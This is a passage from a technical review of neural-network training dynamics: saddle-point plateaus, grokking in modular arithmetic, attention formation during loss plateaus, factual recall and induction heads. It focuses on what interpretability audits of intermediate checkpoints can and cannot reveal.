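Rawal and DeWeese prove that full networks follow the same scaling up to a constant factor. The total number of layers affects only that factor. A twenty-layer network with two small layers therefore has a logarithmic delay, like the two-weight network. The delay is far longer with four small layers.

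They measured the unknown factor at one starting size and used it to predict escape times at the others. These predictions closely matched the results for one to six small layers. The predictions also held on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and when ordinary gradient steps or random batches replaced gradient flow.

Γ is the length of the vector given by averaging target times input over the training data, so a researcher can calculate it before training starts. Doubling Γ roughly halves the plateau. The law applies only when Γ is above zero, which excludes some simple tasks. For example, if two inputs are each randomly +1 or −1 and the target is their product, the target correlates with neither input, so Γ is zero. Escape from the saddle would then depend on higher-order terms and follow a different timescale.

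Rawal and DeWeese also point out that training ends when the compute budget runs out, so the final model lacks anything that has not emerged by then. Suppose a chain of four small layers is trained with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of one million steps. Starting at ε = 0.01, it leaves its plateau after 495,000 steps. Starting at 0.001, it would need about 50 million, so the finished model would lack the feature. Finding no sign of the feature would be an accurate result for that model, but it would not show that the architecture or the data could not produce it.

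"Absent" here refers to what the network computes, since the weights may already have begun to turn towards the feature, as in silent alignment.

### Several features can first appear as one

A network can learn a mixture of several features in its first escape from a saddle. Rawal and DeWeese study targets that are sums of several nonlinear features, each depending on its own direction in the input. Near the saddle the network is almost linear, so its growth depends on the target only through the average of the target times the input. If the network has a single output, this average is one vector, regardless of the number of features. The network then grows along that one merged direction, and all the features enter its output together, in proportions that the data determine before training starts.

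For example, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the target contains three features with strengths 3, 2 and 1 along perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and v₃. The network first learns the direction 3v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃. A linear probe limited to activity along this direction would explain 64 percent of the variation along v₁, 29 percent along v₂ and 7 percent along v₃. All three scores come from the single direction the network has learned, so removing that direction would reduce them all to zero. Someone looking only at the scores might instead conclude that the network had learned the first feature fairly well and had started on the other two.

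Features can also partly cancel each other. Two features of strength 1 give a combined vector of length 1.41 when they are at right angles, but only 0.52 when the angle between them is 150 degrees. The plateau is then about 2.7 times as long, even though neither feature is weaker. Rawal and DeWeese compared Γ with other summaries of the target across 18 conditions. Predictions based on Γ were off by less than one percent on average, while predictions that ignored the angles between features were off by 38 to 49 percent.

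Joint escape is consistent with linear networks learning one mode at a time. They learn modes separately when they have several outputs, because the average of target times input is then a matrix with several singular values. A linear network with one output also has only one direction to learn at first. Rawal and DeWeese leave nonlinear networks with several outputs as an open question. Their theory covers only the first escape, so it doesn't predict whether the three features later separate one by one, together or in some other way. The first escape in a tanh network fits their law, but another plateau need not follow.

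### Later plateaus and deep ReLU networks

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study later saddles in deep networks where multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. At these saddles, some neurons are in use and the rest have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that training which starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights settle on a direction without growing much. The neurons that will matter in the next stage can therefore have a recognizable direction before they noticeably affect the output.

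In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle of the same kind, where more neurons were in use. They could not prove this step, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run as an open problem for deeper networks. They also used the idea to design a training method that starts with one neuron per layer and repeatedly adds neurons and retrains.

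ReLU networks need separate treatment because ReLU has a corner at zero, so no linear network approximates them near the origin. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyzes the direction in weight space along which such a network can leave the origin fastest. In the deeper layers, the weight matrices along this direction are close to rank one. The ratio of the largest singular value to the next grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the layer's position, so the lower bound on this ratio only about doubles for a layer sixteen times deeper.

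Early layers can have a higher rank than later ones. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points evenly spaced on a circle and labels that alternate between +1 and −1. In a network with three weight matrices, the fastest rank-one escape direction has a speed of 0.41, while a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. Gradient descent found the faster direction more often in wider networks. A researcher who counts dimensions after the first escape could therefore find two in the first layer and one in each later layer.

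Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits from small initial weights and saw two separate saddles. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network, which suggests that deep ReLU networks need both small initial weights and enough depth to learn in clear stages. They conjecture that each stage raises the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass, rather than the rank of every layer. Their proof covers only the fastest escape route from the origin. Their claims about whether gradient descent usually takes that route and what happens afterwards are still conjectures.

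### Evidence from larger models

Stepped loss curves also occur in networks larger than toy models. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier experiments that varied the starting weights or the strength of feature learning and found stepped curves in residual networks trained without labels, convolutional networks trained with labels, and vision transformers. The stages depend on these settings. A stepped curve is weaker evidence for the mechanism, since it doesn't show that the network was near a saddle or which units it added.

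OpenFold, a retrained open version of the protein-structure model AlphaFold2, seems to learn the spatial dimensions of proteins one after another, according to Biderman and colleagues. Predictions from early checkpoints approximately match the final prediction after principal component analysis has reduced it to fewer dimensions, so a folded protein first appears squashed onto a line. According to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, independent training runs tended to follow a similar progression, which suggests that the data and the task determined the order more than the random seed did.

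This looks like a network learning its strongest modes first, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible. Biderman and colleagues list the mechanism as an open problem because other theories also predict that networks learn simple things first. Some work finds that networks learn the average differences between classes before correlations and more complicated statistics, and other work finds that they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues also raise the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that these patterns tend to be simple in natural data. The OpenFold results are strong evidence that early checkpoints can contain a flattened version of the final answer, but weak evidence that saddles are the reason.

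A large network may also learn some things in stages and others smoothly. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) found that in two-layer linear networks, depending on the width and the size of the starting weights, some singular values evolve as in lazy training while others show feature learning. Drawing on this analysis, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that it may be better to apply the distinction to individual directions than to whole models. In a nonlinear network, these would be directions of the kernel, which describes how training on one input changes the output on another.

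This proposal is based on linear networks and doesn't establish how much of a large model belongs to each group. If it is right, one checkpoint could contain some features that have hardly changed since the start of training and others still on a plateau. The total loss could meanwhile fall smoothly, because steady progress in the first group would obscure the delays in the second.

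## Grokking: a circuit that grows while test accuracy stays flat

In grokking, the network fits its training data early, unlike in the plateaus described so far, but its accuracy on new problems stays near chance for much longer before rising to almost 100 percent. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers trained to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about the numbers' size or order.

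Their best-known run used division modulo 97, which treats numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the possible problems and got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and came close to 100 percent only near step one million.

The wait for generalization depends strongly on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the training set covered 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. For a few of the more complicated operations, the network did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95 percent of the table. A researcher therefore can't tell from test accuracy alone whether a plateau will end.

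### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. It was a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each training step used the whole training set.

The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, it places the number a at the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns drop out, just as multiples of 113 do in modular addition. The embedding (the layer that turns each symbol into activations) supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. The later layers multiply these together, using the identity

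cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, so the network adds up several. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113. The table compares the right answer with two wrong ones, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

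| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answers 7 and 15 are nearly tied. Frequency 35 separates them, and the total for 7 is far ahead.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variance in its output scores. Ten directions in the hidden layer carry the five cosines and five sines. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, above the 4.73 from uniform guessing. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

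### What the tools find at each stage

Nanda and colleagues then applied this knowledge to earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals to track a mechanism as it forms. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the five key frequencies in the network's outputs. It falls once those frequencies are good enough to solve the task. The excluded loss is the training loss after removing only those five frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

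These measures divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

| Measurement | Memorization (steps 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Flat |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
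| Sum of squared weights | Not yet shrinking steadily | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

The circuit forms well before the network's answers to new problems improve. During the plateau, the circuit's scores compete with those from the memorized solution, which amount to noise on any pair outside the training set. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the jump in test accuracy as the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorized one. Restricting the outputs to the key frequencies removes much of the noise, so the restricted outputs show the network's ability to generalize earlier than the ordinary outputs do.

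An ablation can miss the circuit, depending on the data used to score it. Removing the key frequencies at step 5,000 hardly changes accuracy on new problems, since that accuracy is already near chance. But it raises the loss on training problems, and more so at each later checkpoint, because the circuit is gradually replacing memorization on those problems. A researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the network had no circuit for addition.

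A Fourier analysis, which splits the weights into frequencies, shows the finished circuit as a few large components. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights' concentration on a few frequencies stayed roughly flat during memorization and rose sharply during cleanup, at the same time as test accuracy. Measuring overall sparsity in frequency therefore gives much less advance warning of the rise in test accuracy than measuring the particular frequencies that the network will end up using.

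The choice of test data matters just as much for a probe. From step 1,400 on, a linear probe for the sum can succeed on the training pairs by copying the network's output layer, so it has to work on new pairs to be evidence of a general solution. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained such probes on a similar transformer, using only training pairs, and tested them on the rest. An ordinary linear probe reached 50 percent accuracy about 1,200 steps later than the network itself. This probe gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies, while the network at that point represented only 7 to 13 of them. A probe restricted to the eight frequencies strongest on the training data was about 700 steps ahead of the network. Whether the representation appears to come before or after the behavior therefore depends on which probe is used.

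### The measures came from the finished circuit

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies at the end of training and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. Someone auditing the network at step 5,000 would not have known to look for 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and could not have learned them from another run. Networks trained from four other seeds used different frequencies, three or four each, and went through circuit formation and cleanup at different times, although all had finished memorizing by about step 1,400.

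An auditor could have computed the excluded loss during the plateau without knowing which frequencies the network would use. Nanda and colleagues note that computing it separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value gives broadly similar curves. The larger problem is that the auditor would first have had to guess that the network would add using sines and cosines.

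That guess is hard to make for an unfamiliar task. Chughtai and colleagues point out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Even within modular arithmetic, the right measure changes with the operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) compares two Fourier measures: how few frequencies a layer uses, and how strongly its components favor either sines or cosines. The first tracks grokking well for addition, and the second does so for multiplication. Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task.

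Hindsight can make a structure seem visible earlier than it was. In a discussion below his post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda describes an animation of the embedding during training. By the end of training, the embedding's two main directions of variation arrange the numbers in a circle. Projecting the initial embedding onto those two directions already gives something fairly circular, which Nanda takes as evidence that the network began with a rough version of the circuit. It may have, much as directions settle early in linear networks, but nobody could have known at the start which two directions to pick out of 128.

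Barez and colleagues find that nearly all studies that treat internal changes as early warnings share a weakness, which is that researchers usually define the warning sign after seeing how training ended. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not predict when the jump in test accuracy will happen.

### Attempts to predict generalization

Two 2026 papers look for early signs of generalization that can be measured without knowing the algorithm the network learns. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the variance of the last hidden layer's activations is spread over its directions. The score is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, the score fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, on average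 1,020 steps earlier.

They also fitted a formula that predicts the remaining time from the current score. It gives an average warning of 12,370 steps, but its 95 percent prediction interval extends 6,000 steps in each direction, making it almost as wide as the average warning. The formula accounts for 54 percent of the variation in the remaining time.

A drop in the score is better evidence that a necessary step has occurred than that generalization will follow. When Truong and colleagues mixed the activations to keep the score high, while letting the size of the weights change as usual, they delayed generalization by about 8,300 steps. But the score also fell in networks without attention that never generalized. The threshold also varies by task, and was 0.655 for one that involved combining permutations. An auditor would need completed runs of a new task to set its threshold.

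*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses the order of training batches instead. A step on batch A followed by a step on batch B ends in the same place as the reverse order if the loss surface is flat or evenly sloped, but in a different place if the surface is curved. Xu found that the distance between the two endpoints began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization at the usual learning rate, and relatively much earlier at low learning rates. However, it also grew 30- to 50-fold for two operations that the network never learned to generalize.

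A researcher can therefore use either signal to detect that a network is still reorganizing while its test accuracy is flat. Neither signal shows what the network is learning, and both can give false alarms.

### Why generalization comes late

Most explanations start from the network having two ways to fit its training data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) name three properties that together are enough to produce grokking: one circuit generalizes and another memorizes, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. A more efficient circuit produces equally strong outputs from smaller weights, so weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, favors the generalizing circuit once both are available.

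The memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra training example, while the generalizing circuit does not. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing takes smaller weights than generalizing. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network could lose its ability to generalize if it continued training on a small enough dataset, and experiments confirmed it. A circuit found at one checkpoint can therefore be gone at a later one.

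A related explanation concerns the overall size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only at intermediate sizes. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data quickly but generalizes only after weight decay shrinks the weights into the intermediate range. By changing the size of the weights, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone would halve a weight every 693 steps. With 0.3 times as much decay, halving would take 2,310 steps, and their networks did generalize later.

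Whether grokking requires weight decay is less clear. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not generalize without weight decay or another form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions), but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues suggest that sudden instabilities in the optimizer can play the same role.

Other researchers describe grokking as a shift from lazy training, which is enough to fit the training data, to feature learning, which produces the solution that generalizes. This account is compatible with explanations based on weight size, since weight decay shrinks the large starting weights that favor lazy training.

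Two more papers describe in greater detail what happens while test accuracy stays flat. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) prove that the gradient reaching the attention scores is at most a constant times the square root of the training loss. If memorization cuts the loss 10,000-fold, this limit falls 100-fold, other things being equal. Attention then stops learning which tokens matter until weight decay has weakened the memorized solution. This account fits tasks with a few relevant tokens among many irrelevant ones better than it fits the addition task, where both numbers always matter. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks that learn addition and conclude that weight decay removes unneeded frequencies from a representation that is already partly correct, which agrees with the cleanup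 phase above.

### Whether a saddle is involved

None of these explanations of the plateau requires a saddle point. Unlike at the saddles described earlier, the training loss in the usual grokking run is already close to zero, and the gradient is small because little error remains. The sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation, so training is still reducing the weight decay penalty.

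Grokking also occurs in models that have no saddles. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression, where the loss is convex, so every point with zero gradient is a minimum.

Xu's account comes closest to describing a saddle escape. During a metastable period, the two largest singular values of the attention matrices become nearly equal, and the model then generalizes as one becomes clearly larger than the other. This resembles the competition between modes or heads near a saddle, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because strong curvature and nearly equal singular values don't show that the gradient vanishes nearby.

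A saddle could still explain why the network learns the general circuit more slowly than it memorizes. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both losses fell sharply together partway through training. They suggest that each part of a circuit helps little until the others exist, so the gradients start small and then grow together. The two-weight network leaves its saddle through the same kind of feedback. If they are right, limited data lets the network leave a plateau in the training loss by memorizing, while the general circuit keeps growing slowly and test accuracy stays flat. This remains a hypothesis because they did not locate a saddle.

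### Features that change while the training loss stays flat

A network can get all its training problems right while its training loss is well above zero. Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. If there are 31 possible answers, and on every problem the network gives the right one a probability of 22 percent and each of the others 2.6 percent, its top choice is always correct but its loss is 1.5. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether a network can stay at a loss that high while its features change and it learns to generalize.

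They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, using 80 percent of the pairs for training. Before starting these runs, they chose to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000, based on earlier runs. Throughout those steps, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent over the same steps.

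One measure of the features is the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. This share rose from about 2 percent to 12 percent. For comparison, even an ideal network of a related type reaches only 40 percent. In every run, a linear probe trained on the training pairs was 90 percent accurate on new pairs by step 6,500, while the networks themselves first reached that level between steps 9,631 and 11,665. The ordinary probe was early here, unlike in the transformer, because all the frequencies in these networks carried useful information about new pairs.

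They also proved two theorems showing that this can happen in one-hidden-layer networks.

- In the first, the modulus is any prime from 101 upwards, and the training set is a specially chosen set of just under half the pairs. The network classifies every training pair correctly while its loss stays within 0.0201 of the loss from uniform guessing. Its accuracy on the other pairs goes from zero to 100 percent, and the share of variance that depends on the sum rises by almost ten percentage points.
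- In the second, the training set is random, the prime is large, and the loss stays within 5 percent of any positive level chosen in advance. A probe is accurate on new pairs from the first step, but the network only at the end of the period.

The proof of the first theorem relies on cleanup rather than new circuitry. One group of neurons gives the right answers from the start, while another is active only on the held-out pairs and pushes their answers in the wrong direction. Weight decay shrinks the second group until the first outweighs it. In the second theorem, the hidden layer contains enough information before training to compute any function of the two numbers. The probe improves because the fitting procedure finds a better solution using that information. So an early probe success can reflect a change in which information is easiest to use, even if all of it was there before.

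The theorems assume specially constructed starting weights and extremely wide networks. For the prime 101, the first theorem requires at least 515,302 hidden neurons. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not prove that training from random weights leads to the states they analyze, so support for that claim has to come from the experiments.

The training method also matters. Apart from weight decay, it moves each layer's weights by a fixed distance at every step, however small the gradient is, whereas ordinary gradient descent slows down as the gradient shrinks. Deeper networks still generalized when a simpler fixed-length update replaced the original one in their hidden layers, but their loss kept falling as they did so. The results with one hidden layer also became less reliable for larger primes. On a stricter test that required a steady loss, changing features and full accuracy, nine of ten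 runs passed for the prime 23, four for 31, and none for 47 or above.

In the transformer, the result depended on an extra adjustable factor that slowly reduced the scale of the outputs. With this factor, training loss rose by a median of 33 percent while accuracy on new pairs improved, and all ten runs met the criteria. Without it, the loss fell by 7 to 10 percent over the same period. A network can therefore make rapid internal progress while its training loss is flat or rising, but these experiments don't show how common this is under standard training.

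### Limits for language-model pretraining

Language model pretraining differs from these experiments in the amount of data, the number of passes over it and the strength of weight decay. According to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to pretraining. They add that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks, although general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behavior.

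Repeated data seems to be the most important difference. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to continue repeated sequences, the task that induction heads solve. When every training step used new sequences, the loss fell sharply as those heads formed, and training and test loss never diverged. The network memorized first and generalized later when they trained it on only 512 sequences. If a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, a delay in forming a circuit should therefore show up in the training loss, at least on the tokens the circuit helps predict.

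The progress measures are even harder to transfer to large models. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand one circuit in a one-layer network, and a large model contains many circuits that may form at different times. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 report that grokking-like changes in pretraining do not happen all at once. If that is right, memorized solutions could still mask some circuits at a given checkpoint while others already determine the model's answers.

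## What forms inside transformers during a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on new examples at every step, which ruled out memorization, and compared the models before and after the loss dropped.

Gopalani and Hu's main task was a moving sum. The network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16 and must output the first number unchanged, then the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. If the input starts 5, 9, 14, the output starts 5, 14, 6. One layer with a single attention head can solve the task perfectly. They used linear attention because other researchers had suggested that the softmax step causes such plateaus. The plateau appeared anyway, and it was longer when they put the softmax back.

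### Outputs and activations on the plateau

On the plateau, the network gets the first number right and fails on the rest. Other tasks also have partial solutions.

| Task | What the network gets right on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Moving sum | The first number, which is a copy |
| Running total | The first number, also a copy |
| Adding two numbers of up to four digits | The leading digit of the sum, always 0 or 1 |
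| Reordering a sequence as instructed | The right numbers, in the wrong order |

A researcher studying a checkpoint of the moving-sum network from the plateau could find a circuit that copies the first number and confirm it by ablation. The finding would be correct, but the researcher would learn nothing from it about how the network adds later in training.

The network also starts repeating itself. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80 percent of its outputs equal the next output, compared with about 6 percent in the correct answers. A test with running totals suggests that repetitive training data isn't the cause. Neighboring answers in that task are never equal, but the network still output only a few distinct numbers per sequence. When the correct answer was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive sequences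 are easier to learn, which probably explains the bias.

Early in training, the final activations at different output positions also become repetitive, pointing in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in exactly the same direction, averages about 0.95, excluding the first position. If the vectors have equal length, a single shared vector accounts for about 95 percent of their squared length, so a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct them well with one feature. The activations entering the attention layer do not become parallel, so an auditor who looked only at the final activations might wrongly conclude that the whole network barely distinguishes the positions.

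Gopalani and Hu found the same pattern in real language models. They had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, generate eight tokens in answer to each of 100 questions. Average similarity in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, another open model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. An auditor who uses one of these very early checkpoints as a baseline would therefore overestimate how much later training diversified the activations, since part of the change only reverses the early collapse. These checks show that the symptoms occur in large models but don't test what causes them.

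### Attention improves before the loss does

In the small networks, Gopalani and Hu knew which input positions each output needs, so they could test the cause by measuring the share of total attention on those positions. This share rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, including a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely falls. Over the same steps, the outputs become less repetitive and the activations less parallel.

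They then multiplied the attention at the needed positions by ten from the first step of training, which shortened the plateau and lowered the peak similarity from 0.95 to 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 had the opposite effect. In another experiment, they started new networks with some parts already trained. Networks with trained attention and embeddings learned much faster, without a significant plateau. Trained embeddings alone did not help, and neither did trained feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position separately).

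For this task, slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau. It is still unclear why attention learns slowly. Gopalani and Hu point out that proofs based on saddles assume very small starting weights and simplified attention. An auditor would have trouble using their measure because it requires knowing the right attention pattern in advance, much as the progress measures for grokking required knowing the finished circuit.

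Ablating attention during a plateau may not reveal how important it will become later in training. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in the hidden entries of 7-by-7 matrices of rank 2. During the plateau, it copied the visible entries and output zero for the hidden ones. At step 4,000, making every head attend equally to all positions left the error on hidden entries at 0.224. After training, the same ablation raised that error from 0.013 to 0.218. The heads had almost no effect on the output at step 4,000, but the trained model relied on them to fill in the hidden entries.

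Moving the finished attention weights into the step 4,000 checkpoint didn't help either, and the error on hidden entries stayed at 0.225. This is consistent with the moving-sum experiments, because there the other layers could train with the finished attention. Inserting a component into a checkpoint only tests whether the rest of the network can already use it, so a researcher has to train the network with the component to find out whether its absence is delaying learning.

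### The plateau before a model learns facts

To study factual recall, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on each person using wordings it had never seen for that person, so predicting well required recalling the fact rather than a memorized sentence.

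The loss on attributes first falls to the level an ideal model would reach using only how common each city or employer is. It stays there for a period that grows almost in proportion to the number of people, then falls as the model learns which attributes belong to which person.

Earlier research had found that models recall facts about a person in several steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, feed-forward layers look up stored information about that name, and a later attention layer moves the relevant attribute to where the model needs it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the last step is a bottleneck for learning the others. Until the model attends from the attribute back to the name, training on its prediction errors mostly changes how it processes irrelevant words, so the feed-forward layers learn little about the person.

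To test this, they saved checkpoints from one run and trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with those of a checkpoint. The later in the plateau the checkpoint came from, the faster the new model learned. A new model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model then attends to words that indicate the type of attribute and too little to the name. Attention can therefore get worse for a task before it gets better, and a researcher comparing only the start of training with step 1,000 might conclude that the model was moving away from a solution.

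The name-gathering step forms within a few hundred training steps, so an auditor examining the model partway through the plateau would find it in place and the later retrieval step partly formed. If asked about individuals, the model would show almost no knowledge of them. That result would be accurate at the time, but it would be a poor guide to what the model knows shortly afterwards.

The model's predictions about people outside its training data change at the same point. During the plateau, its predictions for any person follow the overall frequencies of the attributes, which is the best it can do for someone who isn't in the training data. As soon as it starts to learn facts about the people in that data, it also starts to make confident false predictions about people outside it. An auditor who finds well-calibrated predictions about unseen people during the plateau therefore can't assume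 they will stay calibrated.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the plateau may occur because the weights are near a saddle point, or because the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person. The plateau's length grows almost in proportion to the number of people, which favors the second explanation, although both could be true. The three phases also appeared when recurrent layers replaced attention, so the delay is not specific to attention heads.

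The training data also affect the timing. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, up to a point. Training on a small group first and then on everyone also increased how much the model had learned by the end. Two models at the same step can therefore be at different stages if their data were mixed differently.

### Suppressing a structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether a structure that appears before an ability is necessary for it. They studied BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured how often the best head for each grammatical relation linked a word to the correct related word.

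In all three of their runs, this score jumped at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, rose sharply only afterward. An auditor who checked between the two jumps would have found the attention structure without the grammatical ability.

The order alone doesn't show that one caused the other, so Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The loss column leaves out the added term. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

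| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was on throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The results support a weaker claim, because the penalized models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. The penalty also discourages every other use of grammatically related words, so some of the damage may be unrelated to grammar.

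Rewarding the structure did not improve the model's grammar and made the model worse overall. The attention score also did not correlate with grammatical accuracy across ordinary runs with different seeds. A higher score at one checkpoint is therefore not evidence of a better model, even though preventing the structure from forming makes a model worse.

The timing results were less expected. When the penalty lasted only 3,000 steps, the structure formed earlier and more strongly after the penalty ended, and the loss was slightly lower, although this advantage faded with longer training. Under the penalty, the model began to learn a different strategy at about step 6,000. When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on well past that point, the attention structure never showed its usual sudden increase, even after they removed the penalty. Removing the penalty while the other strategy was forming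 produced the worst models. A structure missing from a checkpoint may therefore still form later or may no longer be able to form, and it may not be possible to tell which from the checkpoint alone.

Chen and colleagues also explain why ablating a structure in a finished model can't replace experiments that prevent it from forming. Other parts of the network may have adapted to a structure that no longer does anything useful, so removing it can still cause damage. If the structure never forms, the rest of the network never adapts to it.

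### How induction heads form

The induction head is the best-known case of a structure and an ability appearing together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked these heads in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The mechanism usually needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position. The induction head then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at that position.

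Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The improvement was below 0.15 before induction heads formed, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. One-layer models formed no induction heads and did not show this increase. In deeper models, the change was large enough to produce a small bump in the overall loss curve.

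Some predictions got worse after the induction heads formed. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Once it has induction heads, the model wrongly expects "Dursley" a third time, and its loss on "Potter" is higher than before. A test made up of such exceptions would show the model losing an ability while its average loss improved.

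As with the grammatical heads, Olsson and colleagues intervened on formation. They changed the keys, the vectors by which a head finds the positions to attend to. Each became a mixture of a token's own key and the previous token's key,

k′ⱼ = a·kⱼ + (1 − a)·kⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own value of a between 0 and 1. The mixture does the job of the earlier head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change acquired the ability they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

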